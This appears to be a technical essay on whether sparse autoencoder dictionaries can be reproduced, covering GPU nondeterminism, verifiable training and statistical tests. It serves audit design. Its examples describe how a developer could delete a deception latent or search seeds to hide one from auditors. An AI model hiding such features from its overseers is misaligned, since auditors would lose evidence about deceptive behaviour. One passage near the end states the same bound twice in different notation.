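Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much training results vary when the seed is fixed but GPU computation is nondeterministic. They trained a 50-layer CIFAR-10 classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with one seed and 0.027 with different seeds, a ratio of 74%. For the loss, the ratio was 87%. With 50 runs in each group, both ratios are uncertain by roughly a seventh of their value.

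Fixing the seed removed only a modest part of the variation in Morin and Willetts's experiments. They conclude that GPU nondeterminism accounts for most of the variation, which is a less safe inference because standard deviations don't add up like shares of a total. Variances do add if the sources are independent and their effects are additive, and the GPU's share would then be 55% for accuracy and 76% for the loss. But the effects probably aren't additive. If they were, the four separate sources that Summers and Dinneen tested would together give a standard deviation of about 0.47 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.26.

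More recent work shows when a network is most sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to some point, copied it, changed the copy slightly and then trained both deterministically on the same data. They compared the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by the loss barrier,

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell\bigl(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta'),$$

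which shows how much worse a blend of the two networks is than the networks themselves. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a large barrier. The same change after only 0.5% of training produced a much smaller one. GPU noise is present from the first step, so it acts during the sensitive period.

Renumbering doesn't seem to explain the divergence. When Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to resemble the other, the barriers between the two remained. Similar divergence in a dictionary would be a problem, because latents that differ in more than their numbering can't be matched.

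### Whether an SAE would amplify rounding

All these experiments used classifiers or language models, which are much deeper than SAEs. Depth affects stability, but one hidden layer is enough to make training unstable. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change to a linear classifier altered none of its test predictions. With one fully connected hidden layer, as in an SAE, two runs that differed by one bit gave different predictions for 23.4% of images, compared with 24.2% for runs with different initial weights. With a convolutional hidden layer, the figures were 6.4% and 12.5%. Kwok and colleagues found that a shallow, wide network was the most stable design they tried, though it still diverged after changes at the start of training.

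Two SAE runs with the same seed also begin with the same directions. That alone gives little protection against rounding differences, because the classifiers in the one-bit experiment diverged even though they shared their initial weights. It would help if latents stayed close to their initial directions, and there is some evidence that they do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tracks a JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent learns its own activation threshold. After 10% of training, the latents' similarities to their initial directions clustered near 0.8, yet the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

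Suppose a latent ends with a cosine similarity of $c$ to its initial direction in both runs. If the runs moved it in unrelated directions, the two final versions have a similarity of $c^2$. For $c = 0.8$, this is 0.64, just below the usual threshold for a match. If the runs moved it the same way, the similarity is 1. Both runs train on the same data, so they should move latents in closely related directions, and most latents should match.

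An experiment on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that processes images and text, also suggests that latents keep their numbers when SAEs start from the same dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares SAEs retrained with a different seed and data order. Latents with the same number had an average similarity of 0.93, and only 0.44% had their best match at another number. Latents would not be expected to keep their numbers if each run started from new random directions, so the runs presumably started from a common dictionary. If that dictionary was already trained, the result is weaker evidence about SAEs that start from random directions, since Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than new ones.

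The strongest reason to expect amplification is TopK selection, because when two latents nearly tie, rounding can determine which one is active. If this happened on one token in 100,000, then with 8,192 tokens per step, one selection would change about every 12 steps, or 10,000 times over a billion tokens. The newly selected latent's activation is well above zero, so the token makes a full-sized contribution to its gradient, one of about 32 that the latent receives per step in the earlier example. In a ReLU SAE, a latent that rounding switches on has an activation close to zero, so the token hardly changes its decoder direction, although its encoder gradient still jumps.

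Later training steps may correct a change caused by rounding or amplify it. In the GPT-2 experiment with 96 seeds, about half of the dictionary's latents reappeared from almost any initial directions, and such latents will probably survive rounding differences too. Latents that depend on the seed are the most likely to be lost.

### Measurements on SAEs

Most direct evidence on rounding in SAE training concerns number formats. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of formats on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. The SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. One test used a few latents at a time to solve 113 classification tasks, scored by AUROC, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. Changing only the seed moved the average score by 0.0056 on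 Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen. Storing the weights in the coarser bfloat16 format moved it by no more than 0.001.

Average scores can hide damage, however. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages for every weight, and storing these in 8 bits had no detectable effect on the classification tasks. But it made the reconstruction error 23 times larger on the first token of each sequence, where Gemma's activations are unusually large and which the SAEs had not seen in training. In JumpReLU SAEs, the same 8-bit format raised the number of active latents per token from 17 to 70, because rounding erased most of the small updates to the thresholds. This kind of error has the same direction at every step, so it can do much more harm than changes in the order of additions. The published configuration should therefore include the number format.

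chanind-goodfire also compared two runs with one identical configuration. They differed by only 0.000123 in explained variance and 0.086 in active latents per token. Their classification scores differed by 0.0084, mostly because of randomness in fitting the classifiers. The study does not specify whether the two runs shared a seed, and it did not match their latents. Two dictionaries with quite different latents can agree this closely on reconstruction.

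*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests how far stored activations can be compressed before an SAE learns different latents. It retrains on identical data to set an upper limit on the share of latents preserved, and with another seed to set a lower limit. For SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small, a new seed preserved 23% of latents, or 31% under a rule similar to that of Paulo and Belrose. These SAEs trained on only 20 million tokens, which may explain the low figures.

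The same study attributes any difference between runs with the same seed to compression alone, which is correct only if GPU noise has no noticeable effect. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise attribute the differences between their 96 SAEs to the initial weights alone, because all the runs shared one data order. Neither experiment was designed to measure GPU noise. A thorough test would repeat one seed many times and match the latents between every pair of runs.

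### An experiment to separate the seed from the GPU

A test of how far rounding differences can move a trained dictionary needs three groups of runs with the same data order and configuration. The first group, perhaps ten runs, uses one seed and the default GPU kernels. The second uses the same kernels but ten different seeds for the initial weights. The third is a control, with two or more runs from one seed in deterministic mode. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training SAEs on 500 million tokens takes about 12 hours on one GPU, so 22 runs of that size would take around 11 days, or longer if deterministic mode slows the control runs.

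The control should be checked first, and comparing hashes of the trained weights is enough, as in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026). If the hashes differ, something other than the default kernels is varying, such as an unseeded random number generator, and the other groups are hard to interpret. The same paper reports that replacing one nondeterministic operation by hand added about 1% to training time, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's general deterministic setting.

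The main result is the average share of matched latents between pairs of runs, $m_{\text{same}}$ for one seed and $m_{\text{diff}}$ for different seeds. To see what the gap between them means, take one direction and let $q_s$ be the chance that a run with seed $s$ learns it, given GPU noise. Two runs with different seeds both learn it with probability $(\mathrm{E}[q_s])^2$. Two runs with the same seed, averaged over seeds, both learn it with probability $\mathrm{E}[q_s^2]$. The difference is

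$$\mathrm{E}[q_s^2] - (\mathrm{E}[q_s])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(q_s),$$

which is never negative. So $m_{\text{same}}$ should be at least as high as $m_{\text{diff}}$ apart from sampling error, although an unusual choice of seed for the first group could reverse the order. Repeating that group with a second seed would guard against this.

If $m_{\text{same}}$ is close to 1, a fixed seed recreates the dictionary for practical purposes even when the bits differ. A useful further check would be whether each latent keeps its number, so that an auditor who looks up latent 12,314 finds the right one. If $m_{\text{same}}$ is about as low as $m_{\text{diff}}$, a fixed seed with default kernels hardly reproduces the dictionary. Others would need the trained weights or a deterministic run to recreate it, and researchers could no longer attribute the differences between seeds to the initial directions alone.

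If the value falls in between, the next step would be to check which latents disappear. If they are the ones that rarely reappear with other seeds, rounding only affects latents that were already unreliable. A fourth group, with deterministic kernels and one changed bit in the initial weights, would show whether the smallest possible disturbance has the same effect. Running every group with both TopK and L1 would test the argument about near-ties.

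### GPU noise is no substitute for new seeds

If repeated runs with one seed give different dictionaries, the differences show only how much the result varies around one set of initial directions, so these runs can't replace runs with different seeds.

Let $q_s$ now be the chance that a run with seed $s$ supports a finding, and suppose that it is 90% for half of all seeds and 10% for the other half. Overall, the finding holds in half of all runs. An auditor who happens to fix a favourable seed and trains ten times will see it hold about nine times and may conclude that it is robust. The outcomes of runs with the same seed have a correlation of

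$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_s)}{q(1-q)} = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 0.64,$$

where $q = 0.5$ is the average of $q_s$. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, the ten runs are worth about 1.5 independent seeds. The auditor can't discover this from the ten runs, because estimating $\rho$ requires runs with other seeds.

GPU noise could replace new seeds only if $q_s$ were the same for every seed, and similar amounts of variation in the two groups wouldn't prove that. The amount of noise also depends on the hardware and software, so a kernel update could remove it and turn ten apparent replicates into exact copies. Relying on the noise doesn't save compute either, because a run with a new seed takes as much compute as a run with the old one.

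## What a fixed seed is good for in an audit, and how it can mislead

With a fixed seed and deterministic kernels, a developer can replay a training run up to the step where something went wrong. The developer can also use exact repetition to test changes to the code. If someone rewrites the data loader to make it faster and the trained weights still have the same hash, the new loader delivers the same data. Without exact repetition, the effects of a small bug in the loader could be mistaken for ordinary differences between runs.

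A shared seed can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose that a team wants to know whether a new learning rate improves explained variance. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ under both settings, and the scores of two runs with the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between them has a variance of

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, one pair of runs that share a seed is as informative as five pairs with separate seeds. But this gain depends on the runs still being correlated after training. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, changing a single bit caused about as much variation as using new initial weights, so sharing a seed may sometimes help almost not at all. The team also needs several pairs, because one pair shows only the learning rate's effect for one seed.

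### Checking how a developer made a dictionary

A fixed seed is most useful to an auditor for checking which data and procedure produced the dictionary. Suppose a developer trains an SAE, finds a latent that is active when the model deceives users, deletes it and publishes the rest. The usual quality scores would probably not reveal the deletion, because one rarely active latent contributes little to the reconstruction. But an auditor who retrained with the declared data, configuration and seed would get a dictionary that still contains the latent, so its weights would not match the published ones. The same check would catch a developer who had secretly trained on different text.

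Rerunning training with a fixed seed works best as an audit check when untampered runs match bit for bit. If rounding differences could change a few latents, the developer could blame them for a missing latent.

Bennett (2025), in *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science*, sets out rules of this kind for a group of physicists who simulate particle theories on a lattice. Their analysis code should give bit-identical output on the same platform, and any differences on other platforms must be much smaller than the statistical error. Before publication, a co-author who did not write the code must run it using only the files the group will release, at first without any help. An SAE developer could do the same before an audit to check whether the published configuration is complete.

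The main alternative is to publish the trained weights with a checksum, a hash that lets anyone confirm they have the right file. A dictionary with 16,384 latents for GPT-2 small has about 25 million weights and takes up roughly 100 megabytes. The checksum should also appear in the audit report, since someone who replaced the file on a website could also replace a checksum posted beside it.

| | Seed and configuration | Weights and checksum |
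|---|---|---|
| How others get the dictionary | by retraining | by downloading it |
| Same latents under the same numbers | if the run repeats closely enough | always |
| Evidence of how the developer made it | yes, if the retrained weights match | none |
| Evidence of other seeds the developer tried | none | none |

The weights are clearly better than the seed for studying latent 12,314. But an auditor could not tell from the weights that the deception latent had been deleted, because the checksum would match the altered file. Publishing both the weights and the seed takes little extra work. Most people can then use the weights without retraining, while an auditor can retrain from the seed to check the dictionary's history.

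### Retraining on different hardware

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor without the developer's type of GPU can still reproduce the developer's weights exactly. The developer gives the auditor the data, the settings, the random numbers and a log of rounding decisions.

Both parties do the arithmetic in 64 bits and round each layer's output to 32 bits. This removes most hardware differences, which start in the last few digits, but a value close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers can still round differently. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU computed 7.4999 while the auditor's computed 7.5001, they would get 7 and 8. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor copies that decision and also gets 7.

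An auditor who copied every one of the trainer's rounding directions would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer computes 7.0001 and the auditor computes 6.9999. Both values round to 7, but the trainer rounded down, so an auditor who copied "down" would get 6. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values far enough from the nearest representable number, and marks the others "ignore".

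To compare the runs, both parties hash their weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every entry above the bottom row is a hash of the entries directly below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the hashed weights. Otherwise, the parties work down the tree to find the first interval in which the runs diverged. For a run of 61,000 steps with a hash every 100 steps, this takes about ten comparisons. A third party can then settle the dispute by repeating only those 100 steps.

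Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier trained from scratch and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so the log has to cover every value. For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the log took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step after compression.

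The log's size could be a serious obstacle for SAEs. With 8,192 tokens per step and 16,384 latents, the encoder alone produces 134 million values per step. The method needs 1.6 bits per value before compression, so the log would take up 27 megabytes per step, or about 1.6 terabytes for a run on 500 million tokens, compared with 100 megabytes for the finished dictionary.

Renting the developer's type of GPU is often simpler. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly got identical results on a single type without a log, after switching on deterministic algorithms. The fixed-order kernels of the later Verde project also need no log, though they are slower and support fewer operations. Whichever method the auditor uses, the developer should also publish a hash of the SAE's initial weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's function for drawing normally distributed random numbers could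 give different values for long inputs even with the same seed. SAE code that uses this function to set the initial weights could therefore produce different weights before training begins.

A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the rounding log. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU and finds $n$ values that the auditor will copy could search the $2^n$ possible sets of rounding decisions for one that gives a convenient model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this leaves little room to manipulate the model, because every candidate still has to come from the agreed data and settings. In their experiments, changing the type of GPU also altered the trained model much less than changing the order of the data. They leave a full analysis to future work. For SAEs, trying different seeds would be a much easier way to get a convenient dictionary.

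### When shared randomness does carry evidence

An exact rerun repeats both the seed and the data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define a form of reproducibility in which only the randomness stays the same. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $x_1$ and $x_2$ two independent samples from the same source, and $r$ the random numbers that both runs use. The algorithm is reproducible with failure rate $\eta$ if

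$$\Pr\bigl[A(x_1; r) = A(x_2; r)\bigr] \ge 1 - \eta,$$

where the probability is over both samples and $r$.

A match is informative here because the data are new. An algorithm that had learned an accidental pattern in the first sample would rarely learn the same one from the second. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that such an algorithm generalises, meaning that its error on the training data is usually close to its error on new data. (They have since renamed the property "replicability" to follow the ACM's usage.)

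The shared random numbers make an exact match possible. Suppose two teams estimate what share of a text collection is about law, and their samples give 41.2% and 41.8%. They agree to divide the scale into intervals of ten percentage points, starting from the same randomly chosen point, and to report the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. A boundary falls between the two estimates only 6% of the time, so the teams report exactly the same number 94% of the time. If each team chose its own starting point, their answers would almost never match exactly.

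For basic estimates like this one, this kind of agreement requires about $1/\eta^2$ times as much data, where $\eta$ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 400 times as much, ignoring constants.

For SAE training to qualify, two runs with the same seed but fresh text from the same source would have to produce identical dictionaries with high probability. The seed would fix the initial weights and every other random choice. Paulo and Belrose did the reverse, keeping the text and changing the initial weights. Rounding the weights to a shared grid would not make the dictionaries match reliably. Even if each of 25 million weights had only a one-in-a-million chance of rounding differently, about 25 would differ in a typical pair of runs. Impagliazzo and colleagues have a more elaborate scheme that rounds whole vectors, but it works only if the two vectors are already close. Training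 on new text could easily leave the two SAEs' weights too far apart.

It is more realistic to count the finding as the output. The "algorithm" then trains an SAE on fresh text and returns yes or no, depending on whether the dictionary supports the finding. Let $q_s$ be the chance of a yes with seed $s$. Two runs with the same seed agree with probability

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[q_s^2 + (1-q_s)^2\bigr].$$

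Suppose half the seeds always give a yes and the other half always give a no. The two runs then agree every time, so the procedure is perfectly reproducible by this definition, yet the finding holds for only half the seeds. A match on fresh text is therefore good evidence that the finding does not depend on the text sample, but no evidence about whether it holds for other seeds.

### Dictionaries that share a seed or a data order

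Two SAEs that share a seed can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the language model. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues reported matches between adjacent Gemma 2 layers, using Gemma Scope dictionaries that all started from one seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

Suppose latent $i$ starts from the same direction in both SAEs, and each copy keeps a cosine similarity of 0.84 to that direction, but the copies' movements are otherwise unrelated. The two copies then have a similarity of $0.84^2$, just above 0.7, so they count as a match even though the SAEs learned nothing in common.

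Counting the matched latents that have the same index in both SAEs is a quick way to check whether a shared initialization influenced the matching. If the SAEs started from independent random directions, a one-to-one matching would contain one such pair on average, regardless of dictionary size. Hundreds of such pairs would show that the shared initialization had an influence.

Even then, the matches could be real. Each layer of a language model adds to the main vector it receives, so adjacent layers carry much of the same information. Their shared starting point may only have led both SAEs to the same choice among several equally good ones. Paulo and Belrose inferred the problem from the shared seed, and retraining one of the two SAEs with a new seed would test their inference.

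Bennett requires different seeds for different sets of simulation data because a shared one would introduce correlations between them.

Most experiments that compare seeds use the same data order for every run, which is a subtler problem. Lim and colleagues warn that their results don't establish whether stability survives a new order. The average similarity between a latent and its best match was 0.75 to 0.80 across their four language models, and they think the shared order contributed to these high values.

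Reusing a data order can inflate agreement between runs. Suppose that 90% of runs learn a certain direction under half of all data orders and 30% learn it under the other half, for an overall rate of 60%. If one run has learned the direction, a second run with new initial weights and a new order also learns it 60% of the time. With new weights but the same order, the rate is 75%, because the first run's success makes it more likely that the order was a favourable one. An auditor who changes the initial weights but reuses a file of saved activations in the same order would therefore overestimate how often the direction reappears under new orders. With separate seeds for the weights and the data order, the auditor can vary both.

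### Reporting only a favourable seed

A developer can also train with many seeds and publish only the one that gives the desired result. Suppose that a model has a direction connected with deception and that 90% of seeds lead to a dictionary with a latent for it. The developer wants to report that there is no such latent, which is what the other 10% of seeds would show. The chance that at least one of $n$ seeds gives this result is

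$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

Suppose one seed in ten produces a dictionary with no deception latent. A developer who wants such a dictionary has a 65% chance of finding one within ten seeds and a 90% chance within 22. The search takes ten runs on average, which is five days on one GPU at 12 hours per run. If the developer publishes that seed, an auditor who reruns it will get exactly the same dictionary and also find no deception latent.

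The search also makes the reported result much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that 95% of seeds would support the developer's claim and that only 10% would. If the developer chose one seed in advance and it supports the claim, the probability that 95% of seeds would support it rises from 50% to 90%. If the developer was prepared to try up to 22 seeds and report the first success, a reported success raises that probability only to 53%, because the search would probably have succeeded in either case.

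Developers can do this without intending to deceive. Someone may think that a run with an unexpected latent went wrong, train again, and stop when the result looks normal.

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose the seed. In the deception example, one seed from the auditor would give the misleading result only 10% of the time, and three seeds would all give it only 0.1% of the time. The developer has to commit to the configuration before learning the seed, for example by sending the auditor a hash of it. Otherwise the developer could keep the assigned seed and try slightly different learning rates, each of which might change the result as much as a new seed would. If the developer does the training, the auditor can repeat the run exactly to check that it used the assigned seed.

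A developer could also calculate the seed from a hash. Bennett recommends hashing the name of each set of simulation data, so that readers need not wonder whether someone chose the seed to get a particular outcome. A developer could still try several names, since "pythia-160m-layer6" and "Pythia-160M-L6" give different seeds, but a naming rule fixed in advance would prevent this. Another safeguard would be to commit to the configuration and then hash it with a number nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

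A record of every run would help the auditor judge how much searching took place. For evaluations in general, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators who refine their protocol over several runs document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. For SAEs, the record should include the seeds and results of discarded runs. An incomplete record is hard to detect, so record-keeping works best when the auditor also supplies seeds.

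### How official guidance uses the word

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines reproducibility, which model evaluations under the chapter have to demonstrate along with internal and external validity. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent evaluation results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This is methods reproducibility, although "consistent" may leave room for small differences. Companies can show reproducibility through, for example, peer review, independent reproduction, or securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation.

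Some of what the Code says about internal validity is closer to inferential reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the evaluation setting and free from methodological flaws. As an example of how to show it, the Code suggests, but does not strictly require, running an evaluation several times under different conditions and varying individual parts of it. If a company used an SAE finding in such an evaluation, publishing the seed would help with reproducibility, while training with new seeds would help with internal validity.

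The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less specific. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, lists terms that the standard should define at a minimum, including validity and reliability but not reproducibility. It does describe testing as following a "repeatable" procedure, which is closest to methods reproducibility. But repeating a procedure need not give the same result, and NIST expects many findings about AI systems to be probabilistic.

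In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for testing language models. The announcement lists reproducibility, validity and transparency as aims, but doesn't specify what kind of reproducibility it means. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on that draft for three principles of evaluation design: comparability, external validity and cost control. Comparability means using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, which is easier with a repeatable procedure. External validity means testing under conditions close to real use, and a finding could meet that standard and still depend on the seed.

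## How to test a finding across independently trained dictionaries

To find out whether a finding depends on the seed, researchers have to train more SAEs that differ only in their seeds and repeat the whole analysis on each one. Before training, they write down what would count as reproducing the finding. Afterward, they report how often it holds.

Matching latents across dictionaries is not enough to test a finding, because the finding can hold even when the latents differ, and matched latents can have different effects.

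### Deciding in advance what counts

A criterion such as "a latent like 12,314 appears again" leaves a lot of room for judgement. In ablation experiments on vision encoders, Li limited that room by fixing the permitted error of 0.25, two of the controls and the main comparisons before measuring any of the three settings, and by marking every later analysis as post hoc. Li had first tried out the test on a separate development setting and left that setting out of the comparisons.

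Li also used separate sets of images to make predictions and to score them. The same separation matters when searching for a latent. Someone who picks the best of 32,768 latents for recognising court citations will get a high score partly by luck, and can find out how much only by testing that latent on new passages.

The rule should also cover cases where a second dictionary splits a latent into several. Li tested both a one-to-one match and a replacement made of up to eight latents, adding at each step the latent that brought the combined contribution closest to the original. The multi-latent replacement tests whether the second dictionary captures the same information, while a one-to-one match tests the stronger claim that the model has a single direction for it.

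Ablating every latent takes a lot of computation, so Li added a cheaper check that uses only the layer on which the SAEs were trained. It compares what two latents add to the activations:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. When $r = 1$, similarities of 0.9 for both give an error of 0.38, above the limit of 0.25, and identical directions still require $\rho$ to be at least 0.875. On the first set of scoring images, this check wrongly predicted the ablation test's result for at most 1.3% of matched pairs in any setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines. The check is one of the post hoc analyses, but it also made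 fewer errors than the cosine rule on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs.

### How many runs

Let $q$ again be the chance that a dictionary from a random seed supports the finding. All $n$ new runs support it with probability $q^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $q$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$q_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A single failure lowers the bound considerably:

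| New runs | Lower bound if all support the finding | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Showing that at least 95% of seeds support a finding takes 59 runs without a failure.

The dictionary in which someone first noticed the finding doesn't count towards $n$, because it was certain to show the finding. A researcher who discovers a latent and then trains two more SAEs has $n = 2$ and a lower bound of only 0.22.

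Comparisons between pairs of dictionaries don't count as independent tests either. Ten dictionaries form 45 pairs, but each dictionary belongs to nine of them, so one unusual run affects nine results. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats pairwise statistics as dependent. Counting the pairs as 45 independent successes would inflate the bound from 0.74 to 0.94.

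Requiring every run to succeed is often too strict. A finding that holds for 90% of seeds would hold in ten out of ten runs only 35% of the time, so researchers should state in advance how many failures they will allow.

Random choices in the evaluation also add noise. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between dictionaries and 0.04 between evaluations of the same dictionary. With one evaluation per dictionary, the total standard deviation is 0.045. Averaging four evaluations reduces it to 0.028, but more evaluations cannot bring it below 0.02. The choice of score also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against two common scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, both of which measure the effects of removing latents.

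### When the finding is that something is absent

If none of $n$ dictionaries contains a deception latent, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds that would produce one is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a latent appears in none of n independently seeded runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the fraction of seeds that produce it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 0.63 for three runs and 0.26 for ten, so failing to find the latent in ten runs is still compatible with a quarter of all seeds producing it.

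Training with more seeds doesn't help if every SAE with the same configuration misses the direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, for suitably regular data, a dictionary recovers a direction if it is common enough compared with the combined weight of the rarer directions that don't fit in the dictionary. SAEs recovered many more directions in simulations than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will recover a rare concept. An auditor should therefore also search larger dictionaries trained on text in which the behaviour occurs more often.

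The auditor can measure the search's sensitivity by also searching for concepts that the model clearly distinguishes and that are about as rare as the suspected one. If the search finds only 12 out of 20 such concepts, its failure to find a deception latent is weak evidence. The auditor can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations. If a probe can distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones but no latent can, the dictionary may be failing to capture a distinction present in the activations.

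### A baseline for agreement

Two dictionaries with nothing in common can still have an average similarity well above zero. Each latent's best match is the largest of thousands of cosines, and the largest of many random values is far from typical. For $F$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average best match is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}},$$

which is 0.16 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. Researchers call the value for random dictionaries the null. It is higher when activations have fewer dimensions, so the same average similarity can mean different things for different models.

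Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a more precise null that agrees with simulations to within 0.03%. Liu used it to follow SAE training on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 epochs, or passes through the data. At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. On one layer of Pythia 410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null after enough training, for every SAE size Liu tried.

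The null-calibrated study found the same gap. In SAEs trained on a limited set of saved activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the directions was within 1.5% of the null. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind. Someone who stops training when the reconstruction loss levels off may therefore publish a dictionary that another seed would hardly reproduce.

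A rise in agreement can also be misleading. When Liu gave dead latents new weights during training, agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without this step. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to any structure the SAEs had learned.

Chance affects counts of matches above 0.7 much less than it affects average similarities. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly rotating one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its own latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match that met the 0.7 threshold.

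A finding also needs a baseline, because a dictionary with 32,768 latents offers many chances to find one that seems to fit a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some weights frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If a finding holds just as often in dictionaries with random directions, the directions that ordinary SAEs learn aren't evidence for it.

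### Agreement is not truth

A method that ignored its data and always returned the same dictionary would produce perfect agreement across runs. SAEs do respond to their data, but they may repeatedly learn patterns that come from the text and that any network would preserve in its activations.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the latents' descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only when the team replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise at each occurrence.

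Latents on the random copies mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those on the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A finding such as "this model has a latent for the word 'the'" could therefore hold in ten out of ten dictionaries without showing anything about what the model learned. Running the same test on a randomised copy of the model would expose this problem.

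Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds catches some artefacts that description scores miss, such as the well-described but unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in a random GPT-2. A careful test needs both checks, because an artefact that comes from the text can also be stable across seeds.

Agreement across seeds is still useful evidence. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on artificial data they made from known directions. Methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers can't check whether the relationship is as strong there. Song and colleagues warn that even highly consistent dictionaries can support explanations that sound plausible but don't describe what the model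 computes.

### Cheaper and more stable alternatives

#### Predicting stability from one run

The classifier of Lim and colleagues can help an auditor decide which latents to test first. It uses six statistics:

- how often the latent is active
- how strong its activations are
- how crowded the directions around it are
- how much the reconstruction suffers without it
- the length of its encoder weights
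- its encoder bias

Crowding alone ranks a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone and 87% for all six statistics together. These figures exclude latents that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries, and those latents are probably the hardest to classify.

The classifier also depends on how long the SAE has trained. When Lim and colleagues fitted one after 50 million tokens and applied it after a billion tokens, it ranked pairs correctly only 70% of the time. Its predictions are based on how similar latents usually behave, so they can't replace a test of an important finding.

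#### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates with the 0.7 threshold, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of benchmarks. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse, even after the same brief training.

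Building the pool requires training every source SAE, though a modest number is enough. Selecting only the most reproducible latents discards rare ones that matter in a search for hidden behaviour, so the full pool is more useful for that purpose. If one seed in five learns a certain direction, a pool of ten dictionaries has an 89% chance of containing it.

#### Penalising large weights

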